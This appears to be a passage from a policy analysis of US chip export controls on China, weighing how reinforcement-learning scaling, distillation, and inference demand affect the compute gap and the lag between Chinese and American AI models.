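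Beijing's limits fit RL's division of labour fairly well, since officials told companies they could import H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. If a fifth of the chips in an RL system update weights, as in ScaleRL, then 10,000 H200s could do that while 40,000 chips of similar quality generate outputs. At 60% of an H100's speed, about 67,000 Ascend 910Cs could do the work of those 40,000 chips. Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs in 2025, so a company building such a system could run short of domestic chips before it ran short of H200s.

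## Does progress through reinforcement learning make denied compute matter more or less?

Chinese developers have built strong reasoning models with far fewer chips than their American rivals. Critics of export controls conclude that denied compute, the chips a developer would have had without the controls, matters little. Supporters reply that RL now takes a lot of compute, and that reasoning models take more compute to run than other models. Both sides are partly right, because a shortage of chips can weaken a country's best model, delay it, limit how many people can use it or slow its research, and RL changes each of these effects differently.

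### The case that denied compute matters less

One premise is that scores rise slowly with RL compute. At the o1 chart's slope of about 16 points per tenfold increase, a company that loses half its RL compute scores about five points lower, and the drop is smaller when scores are near their ceiling. Early critics of the controls didn't make this argument because Ord, and Khatri and colleagues, published the supporting results later.

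Critics of the controls relied more on the low initial cost of reinforcement learning. Brookings took DeepSeek's low reported costs as evidence against the belief that advanced AI needs enormous computing power, and advised the United States to stay ahead of China by investing rather than by hindering it. Amodei defended the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, also in January 2025, but agreed that a company with a strong pretrained model could add reasoning cheaply. He called this a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could do so.

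A developer that is behind can also save compute by training on a leading model's reasoning traces. Because chips like the H20 are good at generating the attempts that RL learns from, export controls based on calculating speed restrict China's RL less than its pretraining.

Christopher Miller's *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) partly supports the critics. Miller found that limits on chipmaking equipment had badly hurt China's chip industry, but that limits on chips had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from further developing advanced AI. Many supporters of the controls would accept this modest claim, since they mostly say that controls slow China down.

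### The case that denied compute matters more

Followers with much less compute could match a leader's RL run because RL was a tiny part of training. Suppose a leader spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL. A follower with a quarter of the leader's total has about 25 units, so it can match the RL run with 4% of its compute. If the leader then raises RL to 100 units, the follower has 50 in total and can't match the RL run even if it skips pretraining. xAI claimed that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

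Amodei expected this, arguing that developers spend any savings from better methods on training a smarter model, so efficiency doesn't reduce demand for chips. He predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that export controls could stop China from getting that many. He said smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

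Amodei's prediction that the crossover point would end quickly has not held up well so far. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, a year and a half after his essay. Copying may explain part of K3's performance. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the controls.

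Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), put more weight on the compute used outside the final training run. They compare building a model to a chemical experiment, in which researchers try many mixtures and discard most. This applies especially to RL, which has no standard recipe. A lab following the leaders also needs chips for pretraining, because a stronger base model gains more from the same RL.

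The third part of the case is the compute needed to run models. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, told ChinaTalk that even a follower that had copied the best possible reasoning model in its smallest possible form would still want to run many copies at once, on medicine, homework and cyberattacks, and to generate hundreds of attempts at hard problems before choosing the best. His argument is persuasive because it holds even if the critics are right about training. It depends only on demand for answers staying high, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

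The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) similarly argues that oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel. The analogy works if people then drive more than ten times as far. A comparable increase in use is plausible for AI but not guaranteed.

Supporters of export controls, including Brundage, also ask why nobody proposes taking chips away from American companies if scarcity helps. Lin and Heim add that small start-ups would then lead the field. This is a good answer to the claim that scarcity makes Chinese developers stronger, but not to the weaker claim that losing chips does them little harm.

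In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considered whether a company with a tenth of a leader's compute could keep up. Its answer was probably not:

- Inventing better algorithms favours richer companies, if anyone. They can test more ideas, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.
- Copying ideas works in both directions. Even a follower that learned a leader's method on release day might need three months for a new training run.
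- Distillation does favour the follower, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold.

### A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute

Suppose two companies use the same RL recipe on equally good base models, and the follower has a quarter of the leader's RL compute. Both increase their compute at the same rate, and neither copies the other. On the straight part of the curve,

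gap in points = s × log₁₀ k

delay in months = 12 × log k / log g

where k is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, s is the slope in points per tenfold increase, and g is the factor by which both companies' compute grows each year.

With k = 4 and s = 16, the gap is 16 × 0.602, or about 10 points. The delay is the time the follower needs to increase its compute fourfold, to the leader's current level. RL compute grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. At that pace, the follower needs 2.4 months. If RL compute grows only fourfold a year, roughly the pace of total training compute at the frontier, the follower needs 12 months.

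| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Gap at 16 points per tenfold | Gap at 8 points per tenfold | Delay if compute grows tenfold every 4 months | Delay if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.8 points | 2.4 points | 1.2 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 9.6 points | 4.8 points | 2.4 months | 12 months |
| A tenth | 16 points | 8 points | 4 months | 20 months |

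The slope appears only in the first formula, so halving it halves the gap in points but leaves the delay unchanged. A shallow slope is therefore a good reason to expect a small gap in points, but not a short delay. The growth rate appears only in the second formula. In this example, slower growth in RL compute makes the delay five times as long, although the follower's chip disadvantage is no larger.

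None of the assumptions holds for real companies. The next table changes them for a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute, assuming the leader's compute grows fourfold a year.

| Change to the example | Gap in points | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 12 months |
| Recipes also improve, worth fourfold compute a year, and both companies get each improvement at once | 9.6 | 6 months |
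| The same, but the follower gets each improvement six months late | 14.4 | 9 months |
| Copying is worth three times the follower's compute | 2.0 | 2.5 months |
| The follower's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year | 9.6 now, 16.2 in two years | 18 months now, 30 in two years |

Copying does the most to close the gap, giving the follower the equivalent of three-quarters of the leader's compute. Slower growth hurts the follower most, because the deficit compounds. If controls mainly cut a follower's growth rate, as Amodei expected when he wrote that the gap would widen greatly with the next generation of clusters, their effect in the first year would be a poor guide to their effect in the third.

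The follower may also have less compute for pretraining, which would widen the gap. By Ord's slopes, a shortage of pretraining compute lowers scores by about three times as many points as an equal shortage of RL compute.

### How far behind followers have been

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index. It reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. It also tracks open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but open-weight models and Chinese models aren't the same group.

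The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes a separate comparison for cyberattacks. Researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then ran it on simulated company networks. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It got about as far on the 32-step network as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar measurement from October for GLM-5.3.

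| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, reported October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months, about 7 points |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, 8 points |
| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
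| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The lag lengthened slightly on Epoch AI's general index and shortened in AISI's tests, so there is no clear trend. The cyber figures come from different sets of tasks, and AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks.

These figures can also miss a recent jump by the leader, because they record the age of the model that a follower has just matched and leave out newer models that no follower has matched yet. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. Kimi K3 came out three months after those models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was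 well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios presented Kimi K3's release ten weeks later as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 came close on general benchmarks, and Amodei was talking about cyberattacks, so the release doesn't necessarily contradict his estimate.

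Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how useful models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its scores, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If so, Chinese models have gained more since early 2025 than the index suggests.

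### How much compute each side has

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The Chinese total consisted of 790,000 Nvidia A800s and H800s, 1.9 million Nvidia H20s and B20s, and 1.9 million Huawei chips. It excluded smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Both of the larger items are doubtful. The April 2025 licence requirement probably cut H20 sales below the projection. American officials expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to AI Frontiers, though Huawei had also illegally obtained more than 2 million from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a shell company.

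How many H100s a stock of chips is worth also depends on the job. By peak computing speed, 1.9 million H20s are worth about 290,000 H100s. For generating text, they are worth nearly 2.3 million by Somala's best figure. China's stock of H20s therefore has about eight times as much capacity to generate RL attempts as the measure in the American rules suggests. This is the best quantitative support for the view that RL weakened the controls, although it doesn't cover the chips needed for pretraining.

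Harithas thinks national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match the leading American laboratories. He judged that China could already assemble 100,000 chips, the size of xAI's cluster at the time, and perhaps several times more, but that this approach would fail once a single model needs millions. RL loosens the requirement a little, because the chips that generate a model's attempts at problems don't all have to be in one place.

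The estimated gap in compute varies widely by company. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek was much closer to its American rivals in early 2025. Amodei cited a report that it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute falls between these cases.

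The gaps in individual training runs are larger still. These estimates come from the data that Epoch AI publishes with its index:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶, speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵, speculative | 144.9 |
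| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Compute alone doesn't determine a model's score. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of its training compute. In the simple example, a deficit that large would cause a delay of 21 months, or about 10 months if both companies also shared steady improvements in their recipes. Moonshot must have had other help, such as distillation or a better recipe, unless the estimate for GPT-5 is far too high. Grok 4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5 with more than 80 times the compute, and Epoch AI thinks it was inefficient for its size.

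Chinese developers nevertheless say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by limiting supply or raising costs.

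Executives have some reason to blame a shortage for their difficulties, but they have also acted as if the shortage were real. The Asia Society reports that Z.ai cut new sign-ups to 20% of their earlier daily number after demand for its GLM-4.7 coding service overwhelmed its servers. However, AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies. China may therefore have a shortage at its best laboratories and a surplus elsewhere.

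### Why a short lag fits both cases

Critics of export controls can cite the seven-month average as evidence that a large chip deficit has gained the United States very little, but supporters can explain the same figure without conceding that chips don't matter.

The first explanation is that everyone's RL compute was growing quickly. While it was rising tenfold every few months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have been only about four months behind in RL. The same deficit would mean a much longer lag after growth slowed.

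Another possibility is that the deficit was smaller than the rules suggest. DeepSeek bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls, and Chinese companies could import H800s legally until October 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in January 2025 that the controls had not yet fully taken effect, because a new generation of chips takes two or three years to reach users. On that timetable, their main effect should appear from about 2026, but the increase Epoch AI found in the open-model lag is too small to confirm this.

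Training on a leader's outputs also shortens a follower's lag without making chips less valuable, because the follower still depends on the leader's compute.

Nobody has measured how far behind Chinese laboratories would have been without the controls. If they would have been level with American ones, the controls caused the whole seven-month lag. If they would have been six months behind anyway, because they start on each new method later, the controls added one month. Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, so it has no data from before the United States introduced the main chip controls in October 2022.

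### Four goals that denial could serve

Much of the disagreement comes from people judging the controls by different goals. RL affects these goals in different ways.

The most ambitious goal is to keep China from training a model as good as the best American one. Amodei and Harithas both treat this as central. When RL runs were small, controls did little to prevent this, since a few hundred chips were enough for a run like R1-Zero's. Now that the leading companies train at a much larger scale, a follower needs enough chips for pretraining, RL and experiments together, so denied compute matters more. Selling China better chips works against the goal. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the decision to sell H200s to China helps its companies offset their chip shortage for frontier training in the short term.

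A more modest goal is to delay the follower. In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months can be useful even if the follower eventually catches up. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped. Denying compute causes a longer delay as growth in RL slows, but copying model outputs can cancel most of that gain, so this goal depends as much on protecting outputs as on restricting chips.

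RL most clearly strengthens the case for controls when the goal is to limit deployment. A spring 2026 Asia Society article argues that building a good model is very different from serving it to the world, and that even older chips such as the H200 would help Chinese companies serve their models. The article disagrees with Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, who wants the controls loosened.

On OpenAI's charts, doubling thinking time raises scores about twice as much as doubling RL compute, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's RL compute could match its score by thinking about twice as long. If the follower also had a quarter of the chips for serving users, it could answer only an eighth as many questions. This assumes that the models are the same size and the software is equally efficient.

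Chinese models seem to make up for some of this by being cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, which may be far from the real cost of the chips. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Open weights also limit the effect of denying compute, because anyone outside China can run a Chinese model on their own American chips. The Asia Society puts Chinese models at nearly 30% of global open-source AI use. Export controls can restrict what Chinese companies earn from serving foreign customers and what people inside China can use, but not the spread of open models. Controls would affect closed Chinese models more, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently moved toward closed models.

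The fourth goal, slowing research, gets less attention than the others because its results are hard to see. Khatri and colleagues spent about 4,000 GPU-hours testing each change to a training recipe. At that rate, a leader with 400,000 GPU-hours for such tests could try about 100 changes, while a follower with a quarter of that could try about 25. The follower can skip tests whose results others have published, but not those whose results OpenAI and Anthropic keep private.

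The gap in research could grow if AI systems do more of the work. Epoch AI points out that a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model on its own research, and thinks this advantage is noticeable now but not yet decisive. Amodei suggests that it could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. If that happened, a shortage of chips for running models would also limit how much research a company could do, and the seven-month lag of the past few years would be a poor guide to the lag over the next few.
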